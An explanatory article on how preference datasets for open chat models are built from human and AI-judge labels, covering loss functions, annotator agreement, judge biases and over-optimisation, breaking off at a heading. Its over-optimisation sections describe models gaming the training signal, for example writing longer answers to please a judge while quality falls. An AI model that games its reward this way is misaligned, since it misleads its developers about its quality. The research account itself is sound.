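# Preference datasets built from ranked model outputs, and the over-optimisation of their margins in open chat models

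## Preference pairs, score gaps and over-optimisation

A preference dataset is a collection of prompts, each with two or more completions (texts that a language model wrote in answer to the prompt) and a label for which completion is better. The label comes from a person, a simple rule, or an AI judge, which is a language model that a developer prompts to score or compare completions. Developers of open chat models, whose weights anyone can download, use these datasets in the later stages of training to make text like the better completion more likely and text like the worse one less likely. Over a training run the model usually separates the two increasingly widely, and much of the research since 2023 concerns the point at which wider separation stops making it a better assistant.

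### From base model to chat model

Training begins with a base model, which has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). It continues whatever text it receives. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base completed it with George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model that the Allen Institute for AI built on the same base model, gave Bush's name and his dates in office, then stopped.

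The first step in turning a pretrained model into a chat model is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train the model to imitate given answers. The model still learns by next-token prediction, but on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of requests and replies. SFT alone produces a usable assistant, but most developers add a second step that draws on comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern for this step with OpenAI's InstructGPT models. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers to about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked model completions for a further 33,000 prompts, and the team used the rankings to train a reward model, which gives any completion a numerical score. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning to push the chat model towards completions with high scores. Labellers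 liked plain GPT-3 least, GPT-3 with a well-made prompt better, the SFT model better again, and the model that also had reinforcement learning best. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, describe three weaknesses of training a model to imitate human text, which help explain why comparisons can add something. The model is penalised about as much for inventing a fact as for making a harmless choice between synonyms. It learns to reproduce the poor examples along with the good ones. When it generates text, it also has to continue from its own earlier words, which may look unlike anything in the training text. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, add that a model should be able to recognise a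 misconception that half the population holds without asserting it in half its answers. Comparisons are also practical to collect, because people can often say which of two answers is better in much less time than they would need to write a good one.

Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts and asked people to choose between each model's summary and the one the post's author had written. A 1.3-billion-parameter model that first learned to imitate the human summaries and was then trained on comparisons won 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times its size trained only by imitation. This was partly because the models trained on comparisons wrote longer summaries. At the larger model size, length explained about a third of their advantage over imitation. The test was also somewhat unfair to imitation, because the comparison labels took thousands of hours of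 paid work and the team could not afford to spend as much on a set of first-rate human summaries.

### One prompt, four completions

Suppose a developer sends the prompt "How long should I boil an egg for a soft yolk?" to four models and asks a judge to score their replies from 1 to 10. The model that wrote a reply, or completion, is called its generator. The names and scores in this example are invented.

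| Completion | Generator | Text | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Model P | "Six minutes in boiling water, then into cold water to stop the cooking." | 9 |
| B | Model Q | "About six minutes." | 7 |
| C | Model R | "Twelve minutes will give you a soft yolk." | 4 |
| D | Model S | "Eggs are rich in protein and easy to cook." | 2 |

A preference pair consists of two completions of one prompt, with the better one labelled "chosen" and the worse one "rejected". The score gap is the labeller's score for the chosen completion minus the score for the rejected one. If the developer pairs completion A with completion C, which scored 5 points lower, then A is chosen, C is rejected, and the score gap is 5. Four completions allow six pairs. Ouyang and colleagues had their labellers rank four to nine completions per prompt and used every resulting pair, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Many later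 datasets keep only one pair per prompt.

The labels "chosen" and "rejected" are relative. The rejected completion in the pair A and B is correct, and the chosen completion in the pair C and D is false, because an egg boiled for twelve minutes has a hard yolk. A finished dataset often stores only the prompt, the chosen text and the rejected text, without the scores needed to tell a pair with a gap of 2 from a pair with a gap of 7.

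### The Bradley-Terry model

To learn from pairs, a training method needs a rule that connects scores to choices. Nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952 and which also underlies the ranking of chess players. It gives every item a positive strength. If completion A has strength a and completion C has strength c, the probability that a judge prefers A is

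P(A over C) = a / (a + c)

Reward models produce scores that can be negative, so developers treat the score, or reward, as the logarithm of the strength. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by a then leaves an expression that depends only on d, the reward of A minus the reward of C:

P(A over C) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. With d = 0, the judge is equally likely to pick either answer. With d = 1, e⁻¹ is about 0.37, and 1 / 1.37 gives a probability of about 73%. With d = 3, e⁻³ is about 0.05, and the probability rises to about 95%. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the probability, so a single reward has no meaning by itself. The judge's marks in the egg example are on a different scale, so a score gap of 5 out of 10 does not imply d = 5, which would mean a probability above 99%.

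Training a reward model means adjusting it to make the labels in the dataset as probable as possible. The usual loss, the number that training reduces, is the negative logarithm of the probability above. It is 0.69 when d = 0, 0.31 when d = 1 and 0.05 when d = 3. It approaches zero but never reaches it, so on a pair whose label never changes, a larger difference always lowers the loss a little further.

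That would be harmless if the labels were certain, but people often disagree about which answer is better. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) puts typical agreement between annotators at 60 to 75%, and Ouyang and colleagues measured about 73% among their own contractors. If all pairs were equally hard, labellers would agree 73% of the time if each picked the better completion about 84% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of roughly 1.6. A difference of 5 on such a pair implies far more confidence in the label than the labellers' agreement supports.

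### Score gap, reward margin and behaviour

Three quantities in this field go by similar names, and a rise in one need not bring a rise in the others.

The score gap is part of the data and reflects both the labeller's opinion and the labeller's scale. In the egg pair, the gap is 5 before training starts, and it stays at 5 however the model changes.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The reward margin measures how much more the model in training has come to favour the chosen completion over the rejected one, relative to a frozen copy of the starting model called the reference model. The margin starts at zero, and DPO uses it as the reward difference in the Bradley-Terry formula. Training software often also logs reward accuracy, the share of pairs with a positive margin, regardless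 of the margin's size.

Because the margin is relative, very different changes can produce the same number. If training doubles the probability that the model writes A and halves the probability that it writes C, the ratio between them grows fourfold. The ratio also grows fourfold if training halves the probability of A and cuts that of C to an eighth. The margin is the same in both cases, but in the second the good answer has become rarer, and the lost probability has gone to other texts that no labeller compared. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, shows a DPO run on a small Olmo model in which the margin widens while the probability of the chosen completions can still drift down. *SLIME* (2026), which proposes a different loss, calls this "unlearning" when the completions that lose probability are good ones.

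A user would notice the change in behaviour. Someone who asks the finished model about poached eggs gets a new text, neither A nor C, which may be more accurate than before, longer, more flattering or much the same. Calculations on the stored pairs cannot show which, so somebody has to read the new completions or test them.

Meta's loss for the Llama 2 reward model, as Lambert describes it, includes a "margin" based on how far apart annotators rated the two completions. This margin is a score gap, which is different from the reward margin in DPO, though the similar names make them easy to confuse.

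For behaviour, developers mostly rely on benchmarks, fixed sets of prompts with a scoring rule. Four of them recur in work on open chat models:

- MT-Bench measures the quality of answers in short conversations of two turns, and an AI judge marks each answer from 1 to 10.
- AlpacaEval measures how often an AI judge picks the model's answer to an instruction over the answer of a fixed comparison model.
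- IFEval measures whether the model obeys instructions that can be checked mechanically, such as a minimum word count, and a program does the scoring.
- TruthfulQA measures whether the model avoids repeating common falsehoods; human raters scored the answers for Ouyang and colleagues, while many later reports use a multiple-choice version that a program marks.

MT-Bench and AlpacaEval both use an AI judge to score answers. When an AI judge also labelled the training pairs, a higher score may mean that the model has become more useful, or only that its answers better match preferences the two judges share.

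### Over-optimisation and overfitting

Over-optimisation occurs when a model keeps improving on a training signal while the quality that signal is meant to measure stalls or falls. Quality typically does improve for a while, which is why developers train on the signal. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, connect over-optimisation to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. They also measured how quality declines, using a large reward model in place of human judges.

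Stiennon and colleagues had already observed over-optimisation directly. They trained a range of summarising models against one early reward model, varying how hard they trained each one by changing the penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's output distribution has moved from its starting point. Labellers then compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. Light training improved the summaries. With harder training, the reward model predicted further gains while the labellers' ratings fell, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with human preference.

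DPO trains on the reward margin between the labelled responses, with no separate reward model to exploit. Over-optimisation can still occur because the labels are an imperfect record of what users want. If the judge in the egg example scored long answers too highly, a model could widen its margin on thousands of pairs by learning to write longer answers.

Overfitting and over-optimisation have similar symptoms but are different failures. An overfitted model has memorised its training examples, so it does well on them and worse on fresh examples of the same task. As Lambert points out, both results measure the same thing on different data. In over-optimisation, the model may have learned the training signal well, but the signal has diverged from the goal. The standard check for overfitting is to test the model on held-out pairs. This detects memorisation but not a preference for length, because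 the same judge labelled the held-out pairs.

Held-out loss and human ratings can even move in opposite directions. When Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on human demonstrations, the models began to overfit after one epoch (a full pass through the data), and their loss on held-out text got worse. The team still trained for 16 epochs because the reward model's scores and human ratings kept improving. Their reward models overfitted more clearly. When the team shuffled all the pairs together, each completion appeared several times in a single pass, and the model overfitted before the pass ended. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt together fixed the problem.

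More data helps against both, which makes them somewhat harder to tell apart. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on more comparisons held up better under optimisation. In their tests, four passes over the same comparisons gave the same final quality as one pass, while one pass over four times as many comparisons did substantially better. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that over-optimisation in DPO and its relatives sets in before the model has completed one epoch. At that stage the model has not seen any pair twice, so repeated exposure to a small dataset cannot be the whole explanation.

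## Preference labels given by people

The first public preference datasets for chat models recorded people's choices. The projects behind them differed in whom they asked, what those people saw and how much of each opinion they stored. These decisions matter most when two completions are close in quality, because the label may then reflect a considered judgement or a nearly random choice.

### Who labelled, and what they saw

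For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers, mostly in the United States, held open-ended conversations with Anthropic's language models. At each turn, the worker saw two completions and picked one to continue from. For the helpfulness data, workers picked the more helpful and honest completion. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, such as help with planning a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful completion, so the other one counts as better. Anthropic largely let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. It chose which workers to keep based on the quality of their conversations, guessing that people who wrote well would also judge well. It did not expect them to check many facts, and they often preferred completions with web addresses that did not work.

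*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a web application that more than 13,500 volunteers used to write and judge conversations. One volunteer wrote a prompt, others replied as the assistant, and others ranked the replies to the same message. Volunteers could also rate messages on five-point scales for qualities such as creativity and politeness. When volunteers ranked the same replies differently, OpenAssistant merged their rankings with a variant of Tideman's method, a voting rule that builds one order starting from the clearest pairwise majorities. Models wrote about 5% of the messages, so most pairs from this dataset compare one person's writing with another's.

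The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) infers preferences from Reddit votes instead of using a labelling task. It draws on questions from 18 forums, on subjects from cooking to legal advice, and compares the scores of pairs of comments. Early comments tend to score higher because more people see them, so SHP counts a comment as preferred only if it was posted later than the other and still scored higher. This removes the bias towards early comments, but the scores are still biased because Reddit users can see them and a high score attracts further votes. The preferred comment is also not necessarily the more factual one.

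Chatbot Arena gets its labels from people trying out chatbots. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes how a visitor types any prompt, sees completions from two unnamed models side by side, and votes for model A, model B, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, which stops people from judging a model by its reputation (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). By the time of *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), the site had collected over 3 million votes. It matched models of similar strength more often because those results were the least certain, so its votes include many close comparisons.

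NVIDIA's HelpSteer series began with ratings and later added comparisons. *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) used about 200 annotators, who rated each completion by itself, from 0 to 4, on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The separate verbosity rating was meant to help a model distinguish length from quality. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) used about 1,000 annotators, required at least three for each completion, and had each annotator rate both completions of a prompt in turn. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) added direct comparisons of the same completions, with a short written reason for each choice.

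*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparisons to science, programming and 13 languages other than English. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part. Annotators needed a relevant degree for science questions, software engineering work experience for code, and fluency for the other languages. They could search the internet but not use language models.

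| Dataset | Texts compared | Stored label | Size | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic helpful and harmless | Model completions | Chosen or rejected | About 118,000 helpful and 44,000 harmless comparisons | MIT |
| OpenAssistant | Mostly human replies | Ranking, plus ratings | 161,443 messages, 461,292 ratings | Apache 2.0 |
| SHP | Human comments | Preferred comment, plus ratio of scores | 385,563 pairs | Scraped under Reddit's API terms; users own their comments |
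| Chatbot Arena, January 2024 | Model completions | A, B, tie or both bad | About 243,000 votes | Users consent to public release |
| HelpSteer | Model completions | Five ratings from 0 to 4 | 37,120 rated completions | CC-BY-4.0 |
| HelpSteer2 | Mostly model completions | Five ratings from 0 to 4 | 10,681 prompts, two completions each | CC-BY-4.0 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Same as HelpSteer2 | Strength from −3 to 3 | 7,118 pairs after filtering | CC-BY-4.0 |
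| HelpSteer3-Preference | Model completions | Strength from −3 to 3 | 40,476 pairs, including ties | CC-BY-4.0 |

The licences mattered to companies because MIT, Apache 2.0 and CC-BY-4.0 all allow commercial use. OpenAI's terms, by contrast, forbid customers to use its models' output to develop competing models, which makes training on GPT-4's labels a legal risk. NVIDIA gave this as one reason for paying people to label instead. It also removed ChatGPT's replies from the user conversations that supplied most of the HelpSteer2 prompts.

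### From "slightly better" to a number

Anthropic's interface let workers indicate how strongly they preferred one output over another, but Bai and colleagues used these ratings only to drop the weakest preferences and weighted all the remaining pairs equally. Lambert describes reducing preferences to "chosen" and "rejected" in this way as the most common practice.

SHP records the strength of a preference as the ratio between two comments' scores. Comments with 40 and 20 points have a ratio of 2, and so do comments with 4 and 2 points, although a couple of votes could reverse the second result. The ratio is still useful for selecting data. On the cooking forum, SHP's creators trained a model only on pairs with a ratio of at least 2, using no more than five pairs per post. It predicted held-out preferences, including weak ones, better than a model trained on more data.

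HelpSteer2-Preference labels pairs of completions on a scale from −3, meaning the first is much better, to 3, meaning the second is much better. Labels of −1 and 1 mean slightly better. Annotators could mark both completions invalid, but NVIDIA did not let them call the two equal, because it wanted them to look harder for differences. Three to five people labelled most pairs. The team kept the three labels closest to one another, discarded the pair if those labels were more than two points apart, and otherwise averaged them and rounded the result. For example, it would discard a pair labelled −3, −1, 2 and 3, because the closest three labels are −1, 2 and 3. It would keep a pair labelled −1, −1 and 1, but the average of about −0.3 rounds to 0. The team left pairs that rounded to 0, which made up 22% of the samples, out of reward-model training.

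Under these rules, the three retained labels on any pair kept in the dataset all favour the same completion, because the only opposing labels within two points of each other are −1 and 1, and any mixture of those rounds to zero. But the rules can hide disagreement. If five people gave −3, −2, 1, 1 and 1, the pair would enter the dataset as a unanimous "slightly better" for the second completion, even though two of the five clearly preferred the first.

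HelpSteer2 has both ratings and comparisons for the same completions, so score gaps can be checked against people's direct preferences. When two completions had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. The gap was one point for 58% of slight preferences, and three or four points for 93.4% of strong ones. Large gaps therefore go with strong preferences, but a small gap predicts much less reliably what people would choose in a direct comparison.

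The recorded preference strengths also depend on which company manages the annotators. In HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators from Scale AI most often gave labels near 2 or −2, while labels from Translated, which handled the multilingual data, clustered around zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may train its annotators to give firmer judgements, or that the multilingual prompts were easier. Either way, the same recorded strength may not mean the same thing in both parts of the dataset.

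### The margin term in Llama 2

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its open chat models, describes a way to use preference strength in training. Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between two completions and marked their choice as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". Meta collected about 1.4 million such comparisons. It did not release them, but it did publish the loss it used for its reward models:

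loss = −log σ(d − m)

Here σ is the logistic function, d is the reward difference as before, and m is a margin that depends on the annotator's label. When m = 0, this is the ordinary loss. Meta tried two sets of values for m. The last two columns below are calculated from the formula using the set with larger values.

| Label | m, small | m, large | Loss at d = 1 | d needed for a loss of 0.31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
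| Significantly better | 1 | 3 | 2.13 | 4 |
| Better | 2/3 | 2 | 1.31 | 3 |
| Slightly better | 1/3 | 1 | 0.69 | 2 |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 0 | 0 | 0.31 | 1 |

Suppose an annotator in the boiled-egg example finds A significantly better than the irrelevant answer D, but only slightly better than the briefer correct answer B. If the reward model scores A one point above each, the loss is 2.13 on the first pair and 0.69 on the second, so training pushes harder to separate A from D than from B. The margin doesn't cap d, because the loss on the first pair keeps falling even after d reaches 4.

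On Meta's helpfulness test set, the larger margin raised the share of pairs that the reward model ordered correctly only slightly, from 62.5% to 62.9%, and the smaller margin raised it to 63.0%. With the larger margin, accuracy rose from 79.1% to 80.7% on "significantly better" pairs and fell from 54.5% to 54.3% on "negligibly better" pairs.

The margin also pushed the rewards towards two extremes, especially at the larger setting. Meta's team saw this as a reason to work on calibration, because reinforcement learning can be sensitive to how rewards are distributed. Bai and colleagues had trained a model with the ordinary loss on helpfulness data alone, and found that its reward differences predicted human choices at very nearly the rate given by the Bradley-Terry formula. Adding a margin makes the differences larger than they would be under that formula, so they no longer translate directly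 into probabilities.

Later tests also showed limited benefits. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports only minor improvements from a margin on pairs that already differed strongly, although a margin on all the data did help. According to Lambert, Meta dropped the margin term for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing returns. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues compared losses on RewardBench, a test of whether reward models prefer the better of two completions. The ordinary loss and the margin loss both scored 91.5. A third version, which multiplies the ordinary loss by the preference strength, scored 92.7. This version counts a "much better" pair three times as much as a "slightly better" one, without requiring any particular reward difference. NVIDIA used it again for HelpSteer3-Preference. Preference strength seems to carry useful information, but treating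 it as a required distance between rewards has not been the best way to use it.

### How often annotators agree

OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on about 63% of comparisons, a rate Bai and colleagues called poor. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), 58 skilled labellers, mostly graduate students, compared answers to the MT-Bench questions. Pairs of labellers agreed 81% of the time on first-turn answers when neither voted for a tie, where random voting would give 50%. With ties included, agreement was 63%, against 33% for random voting. Many of their disagreements were therefore about whether the answers differed meaningfully.

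Agreement also depends on which models people are comparing. Chiang and colleagues had graduate students relabel 160 Arena battles, checking facts with a search engine. Two of these experts agreed 90% of the time when comparing GPT-4-Turbo with the much weaker Llama-2-13B, but 79% when comparing it with GPT-3.5-Turbo. Visitors' votes matched the experts' choices in 73% to 83% of cases.

NVIDIA measures agreement between annotators with weighted Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The weighting penalises large disagreements much more than small ones. For helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer2, kappa rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the team clarified its guidelines, removed unreliable annotators and kept only the three closest ratings. A final round of filtering raised it to 0.791, by which point the team had discarded about half of all annotations.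 For the direct comparisons in HelpSteer2-Preference, filtering raised kappa from 0.489 to 0.878. HelpSteer3-Preference reports a kappa of 0.890 after filtering.

The filtered figures are a poor measure of how readily people agree, because the filter removes disagreement. The 0.489 figure is a better guide to how hard the task was. Filtering may still produce better training data, but the filtered dataset understates how uncertain the labellers were.

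Meta's annotators for Llama 2 agreed less when two completions were similar, and its reward models did little better than chance on pairs labelled "negligibly better". As the chat models improved, that label made up a growing share of new labels, because annotators increasingly had to choose between two good answers.

Asking a few more people helps little when the completions are close in quality. If each labeller picks the better completion 84% of the time, a majority of three is right 93% of the time. If the completions are so close that each labeller is right only 55% of the time, a majority of three is right 57% of the time, and reaching 84% would take about a hundred labellers. The ordinary loss treats all these labels as equally certain.

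### Mistakes and differences of taste

That calculation assumes that one completion is really better. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes label noise, which includes annotators' mistakes, from preference ambiguity, where several answers may be valid for different users. One person may like a detailed answer that another finds too long. More labels can correct for mistakes, but if the disagreement is about taste, they only measure more precisely how opinion divides, and marking one answer as chosen misrepresents everyone who preferred the other.

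In a study of Chatbot Arena, Chiang and colleagues attributed most disagreement between experts to prompts with no single right answer. Visitors to the site agreed with experts 5 to 10 percentage points less often than experts agreed with each other, and the team attributed most of that gap to visitors overlooking factual errors. The evidence for this is mixed, because in the battles against GPT-3.5-Turbo one expert agreed with the visitors 83% of the time and with the other expert only 79%.

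*Hidden Consensus* (2026) reviews research showing that disagreement can reflect ambiguous wording or different values, and that majority voting can under-represent some social groups. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) raise the possibility that some annotators have no real opinion and make one up when asked. In two human-feedback datasets, they found that inconsistent answers leaned in particular directions instead of cancelling out. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

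Asking people to compare the same two completions twice can help to explain why they disagree. Someone who changes their answer is probably guessing or has no firm view, while two people who disagree and both repeat their answers have different tastes. A dataset that stores only one chosen and one rejected completion doesn't record whether answers changed or people disagreed.

### Use in open models

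The older datasets were useful mainly for getting started. Meta trained early Llama 2 reward models on public comparisons, including Anthropic's and SHP, while it collected its own data, then kept using them because it saw no harm from them. By June 2024, Wang and colleagues considered Anthropic's data, OpenAssistant and the first HelpSteer less relevant for training the best-aligned models (*HelpSteer2*). One reason is that newer models had overtaken those that produced the completions in Anthropic's data.

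Developers were still using the later HelpSteer sets to train open models in 2024 and 2025. NVIDIA used HelpSteer2 and its added comparisons to train the reward model for Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct. It also trained a reward model on HelpSteer3-Preference and used it to tune Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Skywork-Preference and INF-ORM-Preference, two collections for training reward models, combine HelpSteer2 with other datasets, some of them labelled by AI judges.

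## Scores given by an AI judge

Paying people for every comparison limits the size of a preference dataset, so in 2023 developers of open chat models began using AI judges on a large scale. The best-known dataset made this way is UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) note in *ActiveUltraFeedback* that several later open models, including Zephyr, Tülu 3 and Olmo 2, used UltraFeedback's data or method.

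### Building UltraFeedback

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) collected 63,967 instructions from six public sources for *UltraFeedback*. They took 20,000 from ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, and 10,000 each from UltraChat and Evol-Instruct, which contain requests written by language models. They also sampled the language tasks in FLAN and added questions from TruthfulQA and from FalseQA, whose questions rest on false premises. The training data of a model trained on the unfiltered dataset may therefore include questions from the TruthfulQA benchmark. The team removed 48 instructions that overlapped with three other test sets, but left later users to check the remaining benchmarks for overlap.

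For each instruction, the team drew four models at random from a pool of 17. Three were commercial (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Google's Bard), ten came from the Llama family, including Llama 2 Chat and WizardLM in three sizes each, and four were unrelated open models such as Falcon-40B. Before each completion, the model received a randomly chosen principle, such as an instruction to be honest about what it did not know. This made the completions, 255,864 in total, more varied.

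The pool included models of different sizes from the same family so that writing style would be less tied to quality. If one family wrote all the good completions, a reward model could score well by recognising that family's style. The 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat write in a similar style but differ in ability, so the same style appears in both better and worse completions. This only partly worked. Larger models generally scored higher, and the GPT models scored highest on all four qualities the judge rated, so their style was still associated with high scores.

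### Four completions in one prompt

GPT-4 scored every completion from 1 to 5 on four qualities:

- Instruction-following: whether the completion does what the user asked, within the limits the user set.
- Truthfulness: whether it keeps to the facts and avoids contradicting itself.
- Honesty: whether the confidence it expresses matches what the model knows.
- Helpfulness: whether it gives correct and useful information.

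For each quality, GPT-4 received a description of what each score meant and had to explain its scores. It gave each completion four scores, just over a million in total.

GPT-4 scored all four completions of an instruction in the same prompt. Its scoring can shift between calls, and using one prompt means that a shift affects all four completions. Suppose GPT-4 would normally give one completion 5 and another 3, but scores a point lower on a particular call. The completions then get 4 and 2, and the gap is still 2. If they were scored in separate calls, the shift might lower only the first score, which would reduce the gap to 1.

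There is some evidence that this helped. GPT-4 also critiqued each completion in a separate call and gave it one overall score. Cui and colleagues trained one reward model on these overall scores and another on the averages of the four separate scores, adding the same human-labelled data to both. The model trained on overall scores agreed with human preferences 69.9% of the time, and the one trained on averages agreed 71.0% of the time. But for the averaged scores, GPT-4 had judged four qualities instead of one and had also seen the completions together, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

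### Testing the labels against people

The team mainly tested the labels indirectly, by training reward models based on Llama 2 13B and measuring how often each model gave the higher reward to the completion people had preferred (chance is 50%). Training used Meta's margin loss, with the score gap as the margin.

| Human-labelled test set | UltraFeedback only | UltraFeedback plus human data | Human data from the same source in training? |
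|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic helpful | 66.7% | 71.0% | Yes |
| OpenAI summaries | 66.8% | 74.0% | Yes |
| SHP | 68.4% | 73.7% | Yes |
| OpenAI WebGPT | 65.1% | 65.2% | No |
| Average | 66.8% | 71.0% | |

The average was about four points higher with human data, but nearly all of the gain came on the three test sets whose training data had gone into the mixture. On WebGPT, a set of comparisons between answers to questions, the human data made almost no difference. The human data seems to have taught the reward model how the people who labelled those three sets choose, without making it a better judge elsewhere. The 66.7% accuracy on Anthropic's data is also less poor than it looks, because Anthropic's researchers often disagreed with their own crowdworkers.

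To test GPT-4's judgements directly, three students compared 400 pairs of completions. They could declare ties, so random choices would agree a third of the time. GPT-4 agreed with a student 59.7% of the time on average, while any two students agreed with each other between 54.7% and 58.1% of the time. GPT-4 matched the students' majority verdict on 68.6% of pairs. It predicted one student's choice about as well as another student did, but that is a low standard because the students often disagreed on these pairs.

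GPT-4 and the students agreed less on reasoning tasks, including mathematics and code. On these tasks, GPT-4 declared fewer ties than the students did and judged that the team's own chat model lost more often. When an expert worked out the correct answers, the results were close to the students' verdicts.

### Ranking the whole list

Another approach is to ask the judge to rank all the completions. Zhu, Frick and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, did this in 2023 for the Nectar dataset. According to *Are You Sure?* (Devine, 2024), several models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B Chat, supplied seven answers to each prompt, and GPT-4 ranked them once. Seven answers allow 21 pairs, so Nectar's 183,000 prompts yield about 3.8 million comparisons.

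*A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes a ranked list as a richer training signal than a single pair. A ranked list supplies more pairs, but it omits how far apart the answers are. In the egg example, the scores of 9, 7, 4 and 2 become the order A, B, C, D. Scores of 9, 8.9, 8.8 and 1 would give the same order, even though A, B and C would be almost equal and D far worse. Absolute scores keep this information, provided the judge uses the scale consistently. However, ranking makes the judge look for differences between answers that might all have scored 5.

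The Berkeley team trained a reward model on Nectar, then used reinforcement learning to turn OpenChat 3.5, an open 7-billion-parameter model, into Starling-7B. The Decoder's *Starling-7B is a compact but capable LLM trained with AI feedback* reports that the model's MT-Bench score rose from 7.81 to 8.09 and its AlpacaEval win rate from 88.5% to 92.0%. GPT-4 was the judge on both benchmarks, and Zhu and colleagues noted that the model needed further human evaluation.

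### Position bias

A judge that reads several completions at once may favour one because of its position. According to The Decoder, GPT-4 tended to score the first and second answers highest, and the Nectar team had to work around this. Devine writes that the team made GPT-4 compare the answers in a random order before ranking them.

Cui and colleagues found a much stronger order effect in SteamSHP, an older open model that reads two completions together and picks one. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, it picked the completion people preferred 72.0% of the time when that completion came first, but only 38.8% of the time when it came second. Its accuracy averaged over both orders was 55.4%, little better than guessing.

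More recent judges vary in how strongly they favour the first answer. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini usually favoured it on 21 of 29 questions. GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, which could easily be chance. The effect also depends on how close the answers are in quality. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) compared a stronger and a weaker model from the same family, and the same model won overall in all ten runs, whichever came first. Such a clear difference in quality could hide a position bias that would affect the choice between two close answers.

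Shuffling the completions is a common precaution that keeps answer order from favouring any one generator across the dataset, but it doesn't correct individual labels. If a judge always picks the first of two equally good answers, shuffling makes the label random. Asking about each pair in both orders is more informative, because a verdict that changes with the order shows that the judge has no stable preference.

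### Self-preference and preference leakage

GPT-4 was both the judge for UltraFeedback and one of its 17 generators, so it scored its own answer on about 15,000 of the instructions. Those scores would be inflated if GPT-4 shows self-preference, a tendency to score its own writing above equally good writing by others. The GPT models' high scores in UltraFeedback are consistent with self-preference, but an unbiased judge would also have scored these models highly if they were the best in the pool.

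Devine had GPT-4 rank answers from seven models, including GPT-4 itself. On average, GPT-4 ranked its own answers highest and those of GPT-3.5 Turbo, also from OpenAI, lowest. Any favouritism therefore did not extend to all of OpenAI's models, but the result can't show whether GPT-4 deserved first place.

Preference leakage, a term introduced in 2025, is a related problem in which a judge scores another model's text too highly because that model has picked up patterns from its training data that the judge favours. The problem can arise when the judge wrote the training data, belongs to the same family as the model that did, or is linked to that model because one was trained on the other's output. Starling was exposed to this risk because GPT-4 wrote some of the answers in Nectar, ranked them all and then scored the finished model.

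One way to look for such effects is to use other judges. Cui and colleagues used their reward model to train a 13-billion-parameter chat model, UltraLM-13B-PPO, and compared its answers with those of older OpenAI models. GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet and the three students judged the same 266 pairs. The table gives the share of comparisons that UltraLM-13B-PPO won.

| Judge | AlpacaEval | Evol-Instruct | UltraChat | Average |
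|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 83.9% | 57.1% | 61.0% | 67.3% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 95.1% | 59.6% | 73.5% | 76.1% |
| Students' majority | 78.5% | 68.1% | 46.3% | 64.3% |

GPT-4's average is only three points above the students', because larger differences in opposite directions partly cancel out. GPT-4 gave the model 15 points more than the students did on UltraChat and 11 points less on Evol-Instruct. Leakage from GPT-4 can't easily explain the high UltraChat score, since Claude 3 Sonnet, from a different company, scored the model higher still. The two AI judges may share preferences that people do not. Each test had at most 100 pairs, so some of the difference may also be due to chance.

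### Ties and small gaps

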